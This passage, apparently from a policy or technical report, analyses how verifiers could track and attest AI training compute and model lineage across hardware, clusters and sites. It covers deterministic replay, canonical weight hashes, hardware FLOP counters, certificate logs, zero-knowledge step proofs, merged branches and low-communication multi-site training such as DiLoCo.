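All of these methods require someone to repeat part of the training and get the same answer. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

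A GPU splits large sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on which processors finish first. Different types of chips may also add and round in different ways. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) compared 20 repeat runs on a GPU with the original runs, using the same model and input, and four of the repeats gave different text. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

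This is a problem for hash-based schemes because a verifier who repeats an honest segment and hashes the result may get a different hash. A mismatch in the raw bits therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out.

The verifier can allow for small differences, as in proof-of-learning, but then has to compare the weights themselves, because a hash can't show whether a repeated result is close to the original. A cheater can also exploit the tolerance. Jia and colleagues note that the right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the settings and the number of steps between checkpoints, so someone would have to calibrate it for each run.

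The alternative is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. This now works on real models, at very different costs:

- Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with 8,192. Their test left out tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers among the chips in a server. For large exchanges of this kind, the repeatable options they tried lost 64–89% of the bandwidth, and they propose writing custom software to avoid this.
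- *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, repeated all 2,100 steps it tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. Training took about 9–13% longer.
- The developers of *OPEN-1B* (2026) made an entire pre-training run repeatable on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Anyone can repeat any step on a single device, and the data arrives in the same order however the cluster is arranged. But the main matrix operations ran several times slower than in a standard setup.

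Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable inference, because the model's own output becomes training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one early method reduced inference throughput by about 61.5%, that a later version cut the loss to about 34%, and that its developers extended it to fully repeatable reinforcement learning.

A logical unit is appealing because it survives a change of hardware. However, the methods that slow training less than OPEN-1B give the same bits only if the verifier uses the same type of chip with the same settings. A developer who moves a run between chip types could still record the change, and the verifier could check each part on matching hardware. A verifier who wants to check the whole run on any machine currently has to accept something like OPEN-1B's slowdown.

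Even a deterministic program sometimes produces different results when it is rerun, because chips occasionally make undetected errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 errors. Any one of them looks the same as deliberate tampering, so a verifier who treats every mismatch as a violation would accuse every large developer.

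### Different layouts give different hashes

Suppose repeatability is solved and two clusters hold exactly the same weights. Their logged hashes may still have nothing in common. Take a tiny model with eight weights in two rows:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If two chips split the table by rows, one hashes (1, 2, 3, 4) and the other hashes (5, 6, 7, 8). If they split it down the middle, one hashes (1, 2, 5, 6) and the other hashes (3, 4, 7, 8). The two layouts give four unrelated hashes for the same model. Developers change layouts for ordinary reasons, such as resuming a run on a different number of chips.

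In Shavit's scheme, the verifier can work around this by starting from the whole model. The neutral cluster recreates the full weights from the transcript, cuts out the slice that the chip held, and compares it with the logged shard. This requires a record of which slice each chip held at the time. A fake model could also contain the right shard but differ everywhere else. Shavit argues informally that producing such a model would be about as hard as forging a whole transcript, because the rest of the model would need a believable history too.

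A job needs an identity that doesn't depend on the layout, so everyone has to hash the weights in the same canonical form. That form would have to specify at least the names and order of the tables of weights, the order of the numbers within each table, the number format, and the size of the blocks to hash. A Merkle tree suits this well because each chip can hash the blocks it holds, and the cluster can combine the results into one root without collecting the whole model in one place. Blocks split across two chips need some extra communication.

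The number format matters because training software often keeps a high-precision copy of the weights alongside a rounded one, and the two would give different hashes. The canonical form must also include the rest of the model state, because otherwise two jobs with the same weights would share an identity even if their training would continue differently.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues partly identifies a run by its model state. It publishes a combined root for all the weights after each step, even when different servers hold different parts. But the secret specification also lists the type of chip, the number of ways the developer has split the model, and the order in which chips combine their results, because the proof needs these details to reproduce the rounding. Moving a run to a new layout therefore changes the specification's hash, and with it the commitment that identifies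 the run. To identify a job on any hardware, the design would need to separate what the developer is training from how the chips are arranged, and let the arrangement change during the run.

A canonical hash still identifies a particular set of numbers, not a model's behavior. A developer can reorder the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, which changes the hash but not what the model does. The verifier would then also need a record of the reordering.

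### A small working precedent

If trusted hardware monitors the training as it happens, nobody has to repeat it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype, AICert, that does this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. The TPM measures the machine's software at startup, then issues a signed certificate that binds the training procedure and the data to the hash of the finished weights.

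AICert doesn't repeat the computation, so rounding differences don't matter, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and the measured software. Because AICert uses a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the verifier must also trust Microsoft. When Aguirre and Millet described the prototype in July 2024, it covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it. A certificate shows which data the developer used, but not whether that data was harmless.

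*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar record, with a zero-knowledge proof in place of trusted hardware. For each run, it publishes the proof along with a commitment to the dataset, hashes of the starting and final weights, and a hash of the run's manifest.

A verifier could join records in this form end to end. When model J moved from cluster A to cluster B, the final hash in A's record should have matched the starting hash in B's, provided that both used the same canonical form. The verifier could follow such matches back through any number of clusters to a record with no predecessor. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate their initial weights from a short seed with a known program. The verifier could then regenerate the weights in that earliest record and confirm that no training came before it.

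## How can a compute total follow a model across hardware?

A chain of matching hashes can show that model J's final weights descend from its starting weights through clusters A and B. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier also needs the total compute for that history. Each cluster's meters recorded only its own share, 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total has to be passed along with the weights. The verifier has to decide what to count before designing a way to do this, because developers can honestly give very different figures for the same run.

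### Three counts for one run

The lowest figure is the FLOP that the model and data imply. For a dense language model, each token takes about two FLOP per weight in the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and about four in the backward pass. The total is therefore roughly 6 × weights × tokens.

The chips usually execute more than that. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and these take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them later. Repeating every forward pass once raises the count from six operations per weight per token to eight. Chips also execute work that the developer later discards, such as the steps between the last checkpoint and a crash. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP whose chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation.

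The highest figure is the capacity bound, the most work the chips could have executed, calculated from the physical record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilization of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, so capacity can be more than 100 times the executed work.

Here are the three figures for cluster A's first 20 days, assuming that the training software repeated every forward pass:

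| Quantity | FLOP | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the model and data | 6.4 × 10^23 | A formula, a training transcript, or the counter in the zero-knowledge design |
| Executed by the chips | 8.5 × 10^23 | Hardware counters, or a log that travels with the data |
| Within the chips' capacity | 3.4 × 10^24 | Number of chips × peak speed × time |

Model J's total over both clusters would be 1.3 × 10^24 by the first measure and 1.7 × 10^24 by the second. If a rule set the limit at 1.5 × 10^24 without specifying the measure, nobody could say whether J had broken it.

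### What hardware counters record

GPUs already contain most of what is needed to count the operations they execute. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that NVIDIA has deployed on large fleets. The method multiplies the share of clock cycles in which a GPU's matrix units are busy by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. If the units are busy in half of the cycles and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, the GPU is working at 45% of its peak. Multiplying this percentage by the GPU's peak operations per second and the running time gives the total number of operations.

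The method ignores arithmetic outside the matrix units, which makes up only about 0.2% of the FLOP in a typical transformer layer. A developer could try to hide work in the other units, but on an H100 they perform one-sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the matrix units. The method counts padding, the zeros that fill the last tiles when a GPU cuts matrices into tiles of fixed size. Padding adds 2–3% to the count on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions.

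The formulas in training software can be much further off. Pedersen and colleagues compared them with the hardware measure on 608 training jobs. One group of jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model whose experts worked on compressed data, but the software's formula treated the data as full size and overstated the FLOP about threefold. For a representative job, the software reported 54.27% of peak speed when the hardware counters showed 25.58%. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18.45%. Excluding the 82 jobs affected by this error or a similar one raised the correlation between the two measures from 0.53 to 0.78.

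Both of those errors inflated the total. A developer who wanted to stay under a threshold would prefer a formula that leaves something out, and a verifier could use the counters to catch it. There are some obstacles, however:

- The counters don't distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, so the verifier needs a breakdown from somewhere else.
- The counters include everything a chip does, so they can't separate one job's operations from another's.
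- O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset today's performance counters. They propose secure meters that users can't reset, with signed readings, and counters that keep their value when the power goes off. Writing a fast-changing total to permanent memory is slow and wears the memory out, so they suggest saving it about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails.

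### The total that a law asks for

Even a perfect count of executed operations may not be the number a regulator wants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex, *Training compute of general-purpose AI models*, on what developers should add up when checking whether a model counts as a systemic risk.

| Include | May leave out |
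|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the weights | Recomputation to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another |
| | Training reward models, evaluations, and failed experiments |

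If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100. A 6 × weights × tokens estimate for the final training misses that generation. A hardware counter would include it if the verifier was metering the chips that generated the samples, but it would also include recomputation, which the developer may leave out of the total.

The European Commission accepts a compute estimate based on either the model's architecture or the hardware. The hardware estimate is number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization. The Commission asks for accuracy within 30% and counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Its worked examples for the hardware method assume 50% utilization, but the 608 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged about 25%. For a job at that average, the assumption would double the total.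 A 30% tolerance may be workable for deciding who has to notify a regulator, but a treaty verifier checking a developer just under a hard limit would need a tighter one.

### A log that travels with the data

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the report series on guarantee processors, suggests giving every intermediate result a "receipt" that states how much computation went into it. In the second part, Petrie and Aarne turn this into a protocol in which each accelerator's guarantee processor keeps a log with one entry per source of computation.

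1. The operator switches the accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The guarantee processor generates a new session ID and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the guarantee processor raises the count. It could take the numbers from performance counters, the code that the chip runs, or power use.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor puts its entire log in front of the data.
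5. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources missing from its own log. For sources that both logs contain, it keeps the higher count.
6. When data leaves the system, such as a finished checkpoint, it can carry a signed certificate containing the detailed log.

The total for any piece of data is the sum of the entries in its log.

A single running total, though simpler, counts work twice when data makes a round trip. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one accelerator performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first accelerator adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000. The true figure is 3,000, but a single total doesn't show that the first accelerator's work is already included. With separate entries, the returned log lists 2,000 for the first session and 1,000 for the second, so the first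 accelerator adds only the entry it doesn't already have.

In training, this error would grow exponentially, because chips exchange results at every step and each exchange after the first would double the total. Two chips that swapped results 20 times would end up with a figure about 500,000 times too high, even if they did no new work. Keeping only the higher of two running totals would undercount, because two chips that did 2,000 and 1,000 FLOP in parallel would record 2,000 instead of 3,000. Taking the higher number works for a single source because its count only rises, so the higher number includes the lower one.

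For model J, the certificate on the checkpoint from cluster A would list 1,000 sessions of 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP each. The guarantee processors on cluster B could check the signature, copy those entries and add their own. J's final certificate would then have 2,000 entries totaling 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^24 limit.

The protocol starts with a power cycle because the log counts all work that could have influenced a result, and data left in a chip's memory could influence the next job. If the operator began training model K on cluster A without first switching the chips off, their counts would continue from J's, and K's certificate would also total 1.7 × 10^24. K would seem to break the limit, even though half of that compute came from an unrelated model. An operator who wants an accurate total therefore has to restart the chips between jobs.

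Each source in the log needs 16 bytes for a session ID and 12 for a count, so a million sources take about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but some messages are much smaller. In the Llama 3.1 405B example of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one layer passes about 67 MB to the next for 2,048 tokens, and a 30 MB log would increase that by almost half. Smaller clusters can also produce a log of this size, because every restart creates a new source. A run on 16,384 chips would reach about a million sources if each chip restarted 60 times. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of counts.

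Chips also tend to start sending a result before they have finished computing it, so the log at the front of a message could be out of date by the end. The proposed fix is to add an allowance for the extra work to the log in advance, and to stop the transmission if the chip exceeds it. Any data that arrives in the meantime waits until the transmission ends. The allowance makes each count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because other chips keep only the highest count for each source and never add its counts.

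The log can also miss work because it travels only with data that a chip sends. Suppose 100 chips each generate one training sample and check it themselves, and only the ten with good samples send anything. The other 90 chips' work never enters the model's log, although the European Commission would count it. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at synthetic reasoning traces as work the log might miss in this way.

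A verifier who relies on the log has to trust the local meters, the physical protection of the guarantee processors, and the claim that no data bypasses them. In a cluster where chips constantly exchange results, one corrupted guarantee processor could hide its own chip's work, but it couldn't erase the other sources, which would reach the rest of the cluster by other routes. A corrupted processor could do far more harm at a point that all the data passes through. If a single corrupted device loaded J's checkpoint into cluster B, it could drop the 1,000 earlier entries and pass the weights on as its own work.

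### A counter with a ceiling

The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues carries its total in the chain of hashes that links each set of weights to the next. Before training, the developer adds a list of claims to the published commitment, including a maximum number of FLOP. These limits are public. Every step proof then updates a counter and checks it:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ the committed maximum.

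F_step is the number of FLOP in one step, calculated from the secret specification. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that run had 100,000 equal steps, each would add 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP to the total, and a ceiling of 4 × 10^25 would allow 105,263 steps. Updating the total takes one addition and one comparison per step, which is negligible compared with the rest of the proof.

This counter calculates FLOP from the declared model and data, not from what the chips executed, so recomputation would add to the total only if the specification listed it. When every step requires the same number of FLOP, the total is the number of steps multiplied by a constant. The total's value as evidence depends on whether the real steps matched the declared ones.

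An appendix to the paper considers how a developer could use more compute than declared:

- **A wider model.** Larger tables of weights produce a Merkle tree of a different shape. When the auditor asks for a weight at a given position, the developer can't supply a path that fits the declared shape. One request is enough.
- **A deeper model.** With extra layers, the committed chain of results stops too early, the changes proposed for the last declared layer don't match, and the servers exchange more data than they should. One challenge can reveal any of these.
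- **More data.** If the developer trains on twice the committed data, half the steps use examples that aren't in the commitment, and a check on any of those steps fails.
- **More steps.** Devices on the network count the exchanges between servers, and the auditor compares this with the number of published steps. This works only if the servers have to communicate at every step.

If a run uses more data than was committed, the chance of detecting this after Q random checks is 1 − α^(−Q), where α is the ratio of actual to committed data. A 99% chance of detection takes two checks if the run used ten times the committed data, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only for undeclared compute would cost $15,000–25,000 for a run the size of Llama's, compared with $7–14 million for 500 to 1,000 proofs of full steps.

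These are good odds against a developer who trains more than declared while the auditor is watching. The appendix doesn't cover compute that went into the model beforehand. A developer could commit to already-trained weights as W₀, and the counter would still start at zero. The paper lists proof of where the starting weights came from as a future upgrade. The count also leaves out compute used to generate the training data, because the commitment fixes the data without showing how it was made.

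The ceiling is also less absolute than the paper's main text implies, because the auditor only samples the steps. Contrary to that text, a developer could exceed the committed maximum without breaking the proof system if the sample missed the false steps. This is unlikely when a developer hides a large amount of compute by inflating the steps, since that requires many false ones. If 1% of all steps are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 has only about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But a single swap of weights, like the earlier example at step 50,000, could easily go undetected, and the counter would continue from its old value.

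A verifier using this design has to trust the network devices and the cryptography, but not the chips' own meters. With the travelling log, the verifier mainly has to trust the chip's guarantee processor. The two would also be useful together, because an executed count far above the declared one would need an explanation, although recomputation might be an innocent one.

### When branches merge

So far, each model has had one line of ancestors. Suppose instead that a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model to state A. (Letters here stand for model states, not clusters.) The developer then copies A and continues training the copies separately, using another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on branch B and 2 × 10^25 on branch C. Finally, the developer merges B and C, for example by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute.

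The total for B is 7 × 10^25 and the total for C is 6 × 10^25. Their sum is 13 × 10^25, but that counts the training of A twice. The developer used 9 × 10^25. The difference would matter under a threshold of 10^26, like the one in Executive Order 14110, because only the double-counted total exceeds it.

With the travelling log, the merge takes care of itself (figures in units of 10^25 FLOP):

| Source | Log for B | Log for C | Log after merging |
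|---|---|---|---|
| Training up to A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Branch B | 3 | – | 3 |
| Branch C | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 9 |

In practice, each row would represent thousands of sessions, but the same rule would apply. The sessions that trained A appear in both logs with the same IDs, so the merged log includes them once. This is why Petrie and Aarne want certificates to contain the detailed log. If B and C came with only signed totals, the verifier would know only that the combined total was between 7 × 10^25, if all of C's compute were also in B's history, and 13 × 10^25, if they shared no compute.

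The zero-knowledge counter has no such rule, because F(t) depends on a single predecessor, F(t−1). If each branch started a new chain with its counter at zero, the counters would read 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, and the sum would leave out A. If each branch inherited A's total, the sum would be 13 × 10^25 again. The verifier could subtract the shared part to get the correct total, (7 + 6 − 4) × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25, but would need proof, such as matching hashes of A in both chains, that both branches began from the same state. After several rounds of branching and merging, it is easier to list every separate stretch of training in the model's ancestry and add each one once than to subtract the overlaps.

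The European Commission requires developers to include the compute used to produce any weights they merge, but the annex has no rule for merged models that were trained from the same earlier model. Counting the shared training once seems the natural reading of "cumulative" compute.

The travelling log and the law would give different totals for distillation. If a developer used B to generate training text for a new model, the new model's log would include B's entire 7 × 10^25, since B influenced the result. The developer may leave B's training out of the European total. A verifier could remove those entries from the log, but session IDs alone don't show which sessions trained a parent model, so the developer would have to label them and someone would have to check the labels.

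### When data arrives without a certificate

If the certificate for branch B goes missing, or B came from a cluster without guarantee processors, the merged model's log contains only the entries for A and C, which total 6 × 10^25. The missing 3 × 10^25 doesn't appear as an error, because the meters treat B's weights as an ordinary file. If C's certificate were missing too, the total would start from zero. A developer could do this on purpose, which Petrie and Aarne call FLOP "laundering".

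In their protocol, the guarantee processor hashes data from outside and logs the hash and the amount of data as a separate entry. The entry shows the verifier that the compute total may be incomplete, but not how much compute is missing. An auditor can later inspect the data, confirm that people produced it, and attest to the same hash. The alternative is to delay unexplained data, which slows a violator down but doesn't reveal any hidden compute.

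The amount of data entering a cluster would reveal little about whether it included stolen or secretly trained weights. Llama 3.1 405B's weights take up about 810 GB, and its compute total implies roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens, or about 62 TB of text at four bytes per token. Weights of that size would add little more than 1% to the files entering the cluster. An auditor who opened 350 random blocks would have a 99% chance of opening at least one that belonged to the weights, though it would be harder to recognize if the developer had disguised the numbers as text.

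Synthetic text is harder to account for because it looks like ordinary training data to an auditor. A model of Llama's size uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so a gigabyte of its output takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to generate, or more if the developer discarded most of the samples. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of outside data without an explanation, provided the guarantee processors keep a running record so that these amounts can't accumulate. A few gigabytes would hide little generation compute, but they could still pass on some of what a model trained with much more compute had learned.

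## What happens to each unit when a run spans several sites?

Model J ran on one cluster at a time, so at any moment there was one current copy of its weights in one place. Many sites can also train a model together. They may act as one big machine that keeps every copy identical, or train separate copies and merge them occasionally. A verifier who attests clusters then has to decide what hardware counts as part of the cluster, while one who attests jobs has to decide which copy is the model.

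### Why training is leaving the single building

Meta's Prometheus supercluster in New Albany, Ohio, already fills several buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that miles of fiber connect the cluster's hundreds of thousands of GPUs so that they work as a single machine. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase and plans to expand to about a million GPUs, all working in lockstep.

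Prometheus is a gigawatt-scale project, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few places can supply that much power, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the site must remove. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that these limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond a single data center, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. The industry calls this "scale-across". Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, list it alongside scale-up (the fastest links, within a rack or small group of chips) and scale-out (links within a data center).

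Lockstep training gets harder with distance because the sites have to exchange changes at every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), they exchange changes only once every H steps, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of about H. Each site starts with the same weights, trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, and then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites combine these changes, a second optimizer applies the result to the shared weights, and every site continues from there. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that combining changes this way can be less effective than doing it at every step.

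Google DeepMind used a newer version of the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training over the links, which carried only 2–5 Gbit/s, was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, while standard training needed 198 Gbit/s. Models trained with the new method scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, averaging 64.1% against 64.4% with standard training.

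These experiments are already large enough to matter for a strict treaty, though the models are small by frontier standards and Prometheus keeps its chips in lockstep. The technical paper on Google's method, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), includes a 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens. Training it took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

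### One run, two clusters

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion weights at two sites 9,000 miles apart. The sites use different types of GPU, and the link between them carries 25 Gbit/s. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 64 GB, so sending one copy over that link takes about 20 seconds. Doing this at every training step would be very slow, but doing it every few hundred steps would add little time.

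The cluster test in Executive Order 14110 required a single data center and links of over 100 Gbit/s. This run would fail both conditions, so it would count as two clusters, each reportable only if it was large enough by itself. Google DeepMind's run would count as four clusters if each region used one data center.

Prometheus is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues call the whole complex Meta's New Albany data center, and each GPU in one of its current rack types has 800 Gbit/s of network capacity, so it would probably count as one cluster. But a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could argue that each building was a separate data center.

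The draft treaty sets a lower limit, counting chips as one cluster if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. The link in the two-site example carries exactly 25, so it would not exceed this limit either. The run's chips would count as one cluster only under the treaty's last condition, that somebody has networked them to perform workloads together. To apply that condition, an inspector has to know about the job.

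Lowering the bandwidth limit wouldn't help much. A limit of 1 Gbit/s would cover Google DeepMind's links, but also ordinary internet connections between data centers that have nothing to do with training.

### Drawing the physical boundary

One answer is to widen the boundary to include both sites and the link between them. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for handing out keys, the operator would list the devices at both sites in one graph. Only the few devices that use the link between sites would need permission to communicate with the other site. The verifier would get one record and one capacity bound for all the chips.

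Nobody can physically secure 9,000 miles of cable, and the traffic passes through other companies' equipment. Encryption therefore has to replace the cameras and inspections that protect links inside a building.

The boundary also has to include machines that a physical record of AI chips alone would miss. In Google's design, groups of chips called learners train separate copies of the model. They normally send their weights to a "syncer" rather than to each other, and the syncer merges them into the shared model on ordinary processors. A corrupted syncer could add weights from an undeclared site, and the learners would accept them as the result of the merge.

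Membership can change during a run, too. In one set of experiments, Google's researchers started with four learners and temporarily added up to 12 more to simulate the spare capacity a company might have at night. With all 12 added, training took 38% less time for the same total compute. If each learner were at a different site, the operator would have to redraw a shared boundary every time one joined or left.

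The other answer is to attest each site separately and make the operator declare which devices are at each end of the link between sites, how much data the link can carry, and when it is open. This suits sites in different countries because each site can have its own inspectors, and the existing site records don't have to change when a new site joins. The verifier can compare the declarations from the two ends.

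An undeclared connection between sites is a serious problem for this approach. Suppose two sites each run 128 H100s for 30 days. Each could have performed at most 6.6 × 10^23 operations, so neither could have broken a limit of 10^24 by itself, but together they could have performed 1.3 × 10^24. The verifier has to know whether the sites were connected, or assume that they were. Assuming this about every site in the world would make the bound too high to be useful.

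Hiding such a connection might be easy. Douillard describes 2–5 Gbit/s as roughly what existing internet connections between data centers can provide, so an inspector who looks for special cables may find none. The pods that Scher and Thiergart propose would be limited to 1 Mbit/s, which is 2,000 to 5,000 times less. If a connection's speed falls between those limits, the inspector has to find out what the traffic contains.

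### A merge has several parents

If the unit is the logical workload, the attestation records each merge as an event with several parents. The run still has one lineage, but that lineage branches instead of forming a single chain.

For example, a single weight might start at 1.00 at two sites, East and West. Separate training then moves it to 1.04 at East and 1.10 at West. A plain average gives 1.07. Google's method gives more influence to a learner that has processed more tokens. If East has done twice as many steps as West, with the same number of tokens per step, East counts double and the average is 1.06.

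The second optimizer then changes the result again. It has momentum, which means that it adds some of the movement from earlier merges. A verifier who has only the weights from East and West would therefore calculate the wrong answer. The record of a merge needs at least the following:

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hash of the previous shared weights and the second optimizer's values | Fixes the starting point |
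| Hash of each site's weights, with the site's ID | Identifies the other parents |
| Each site's token and step counts | Determines how much influence each site had |
| The merge rule | Lets the verifier repeat the calculation |
| Hash of the new shared weights and optimizer values | Identifies the result |

The merge is probably the easiest part of the run to verify, because it is simple arithmetic on each weight, which ordinary processors can do. If the hashes are Merkle roots, the verifier can ask for the same few weights from every parent and from the result, then redo the calculation. For most of the model, Google averages the size and the direction of the changes separately, so the verifier would also need a few totals calculated from many weights.

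Real merges are more complicated than this example. Google's researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and merged one at every step, so each fragment was merged once every 24 steps. Training continued during the exchange, and the merged fragment arrived two steps later. The learners therefore never pause with identical copies of the complete model, and the record has to describe merges of fragments. This record can be small. A run of 100,000 steps with eight learners would have 100,000 merges, and storing ten hashes for each would take 32 MB.

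The parents also vary from merge to merge. Google's syncer usually needs only one learner to report before merging, though it waits briefly for others. A learner that misses the deadline has no influence on that merge, and the merged fragment overwrites the learner's version. The verifier has to expect missing parents even in an honest run, and has to count the compute used to produce them if the rule covers discarded work.

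In DiLoCo, each site keeps its own optimizer state between rounds, and this state affects how the site trains after the merge. Even the latest shared weights therefore don't fully identify the job. The full model state is spread across all the sites, so a commitment to it has to combine hashes from each of them.

Some methods have no single result to hash. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact merge with partial mixing that keeps the copies close but not identical. The record would need a separate child for every site after every round. Someone would also have to define which copy, or combination of copies, was the finished model.

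### What the verifier needs from each site

A record of merges shows which weights were merged but not how they were produced. West could average its own weights with those of a secret third site and report the result as its own. The record would still show two parents, with a correct hash for each. To detect the third site, the verifier has to check that West's training leads from the last shared weights to the ones it reported, using a transcript or another method for checking a run. If West or its government refuses, the tree has a branch with no history, and East's records can't supply it.

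The sites also have to agree on the order of events. A signal in fiber takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles, and clocks at different sites may differ. Google's system handles this with vector clocks, which are lists of step counts. Each worker keeps its own count and the latest count it has received from every other worker, and attaches this list to each message.

Suppose East has finished step 500, and its latest update from West showed that West had finished step 480. East stamps its next message (500, 480). West receives the message after finishing its own step 490, and its clock becomes (500, 490). This stamp must be later than (500, 480) because neither number is smaller and one is larger. But if two events have the stamps (510, 490) and (500, 495), neither could have affected the other, so their order doesn't matter to the training.

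Google's syncer saves these vector clocks on an "event tape", along with token counts, failures and recoveries. The system can use the tape to repeat a run's merges in the same order and get bit-for-bit identical weights. Among published designs, this is the closest to a working record of a tree of merges. But the researchers built it to study failures, and the developer controls it. To serve as evidence, it would need signatures from each site and commitments published during the run, so that nobody could rewrite it later. Vector clocks record order but not dates, so a rule that requires monthly reports would also need an outside timestamp.

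Checkpoints need similar care. If each machine saves its state independently, the syncer's checkpoint may already contain an update that, according to West's checkpoint, West hasn't produced yet. The run was never in that combined state, and a verifier could mistake the mismatch for tampering. Google's syncer avoids this by saving its own state and then sending messages that also act as markers. Each learner saves its state when the marker reaches it, and the syncer adds any earlier messages that were still in transit. The verifier could ask for hashes of exactly these files.

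Using different chips complicates checking more than merging. Google's researchers mixed two generations of its TPU chips in one run without making the faster learners wait for the slower ones, and got about the same quality as when they waited. If both sites put their weights in the same canonical form, a verifier can compare their hashes whatever chips they use. The verifier would still have to repeat each site's training on that site's type of chip, but merges divide the work into pieces that each ran on one type.

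Zero-knowledge proofs also depend on the type of chip, because they have to reproduce its rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built proof component. They leave open whether software could generate these components from a short description of the chip. For a mixture-of-experts model, the proof would also have to record which experts processed each token. A proof of the 32-billion-weight run in the earlier example would need both extensions, as well as a way to handle two sites.

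### Links under different administrators

The zero-knowledge design requires an auditor to observe every link between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The auditor can install a passive device that copies and hashes the traffic, or rely on a network card that attests to its firmware. The card is easier to deploy but protects less well against tampering with the firmware or the supply chain.

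When a run spans several sites, different parties may control different parts of the network. East's owner might accept the auditor's device while West's allows only an attested network card, and a telecom company might own the cable between them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem with four parts:

- The hashes from different observation points have to be consistent.
- The protocol has to cope with clocks that disagree and with delays that vary between links.
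- It has to combine the sites' hashes in a way that still works if some sites lie.
- Organizations that share a run need a reason to cooperate with the verification.

The last part involves contracts as much as cryptography. If West's missing records make the whole run unverifiable, East's owner could lose a model that it trained honestly. East's owner would have a reason to demand good records from West before the run starts, but also a reason to help West hide a gap once the money is spent.

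Low-communication training also weakens the design's check for undeclared steps, which counts exchanges between servers. A device on the long link records only the occasional merge, and West could do 1,000 steps between merges instead of the declared 500 without sending more data over that link. The auditor needs devices inside both sites to detect the extra steps.

The long link is also easier to monitor because it is slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a device that can hash traffic inside a cluster at 400 Gbit/s or more, and building an open, formally verified one is still an unsolved problem. A device on a 25 Gbit/s link between sites would need only one-sixteenth of that speed.

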